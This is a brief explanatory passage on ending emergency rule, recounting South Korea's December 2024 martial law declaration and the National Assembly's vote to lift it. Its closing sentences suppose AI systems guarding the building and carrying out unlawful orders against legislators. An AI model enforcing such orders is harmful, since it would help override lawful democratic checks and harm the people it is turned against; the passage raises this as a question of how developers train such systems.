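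Finally, somebody outside the government has to be able to end the emergency. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and banned political activity. Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but 190 of its 300 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The president lifted it about six hours after declaring it, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

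The legislators succeeded partly because many soldiers were reluctant to use force against them. If AI systems had been guarding the building, the outcome might have depended on whether their developers had trained them to refuse unlawful orders.
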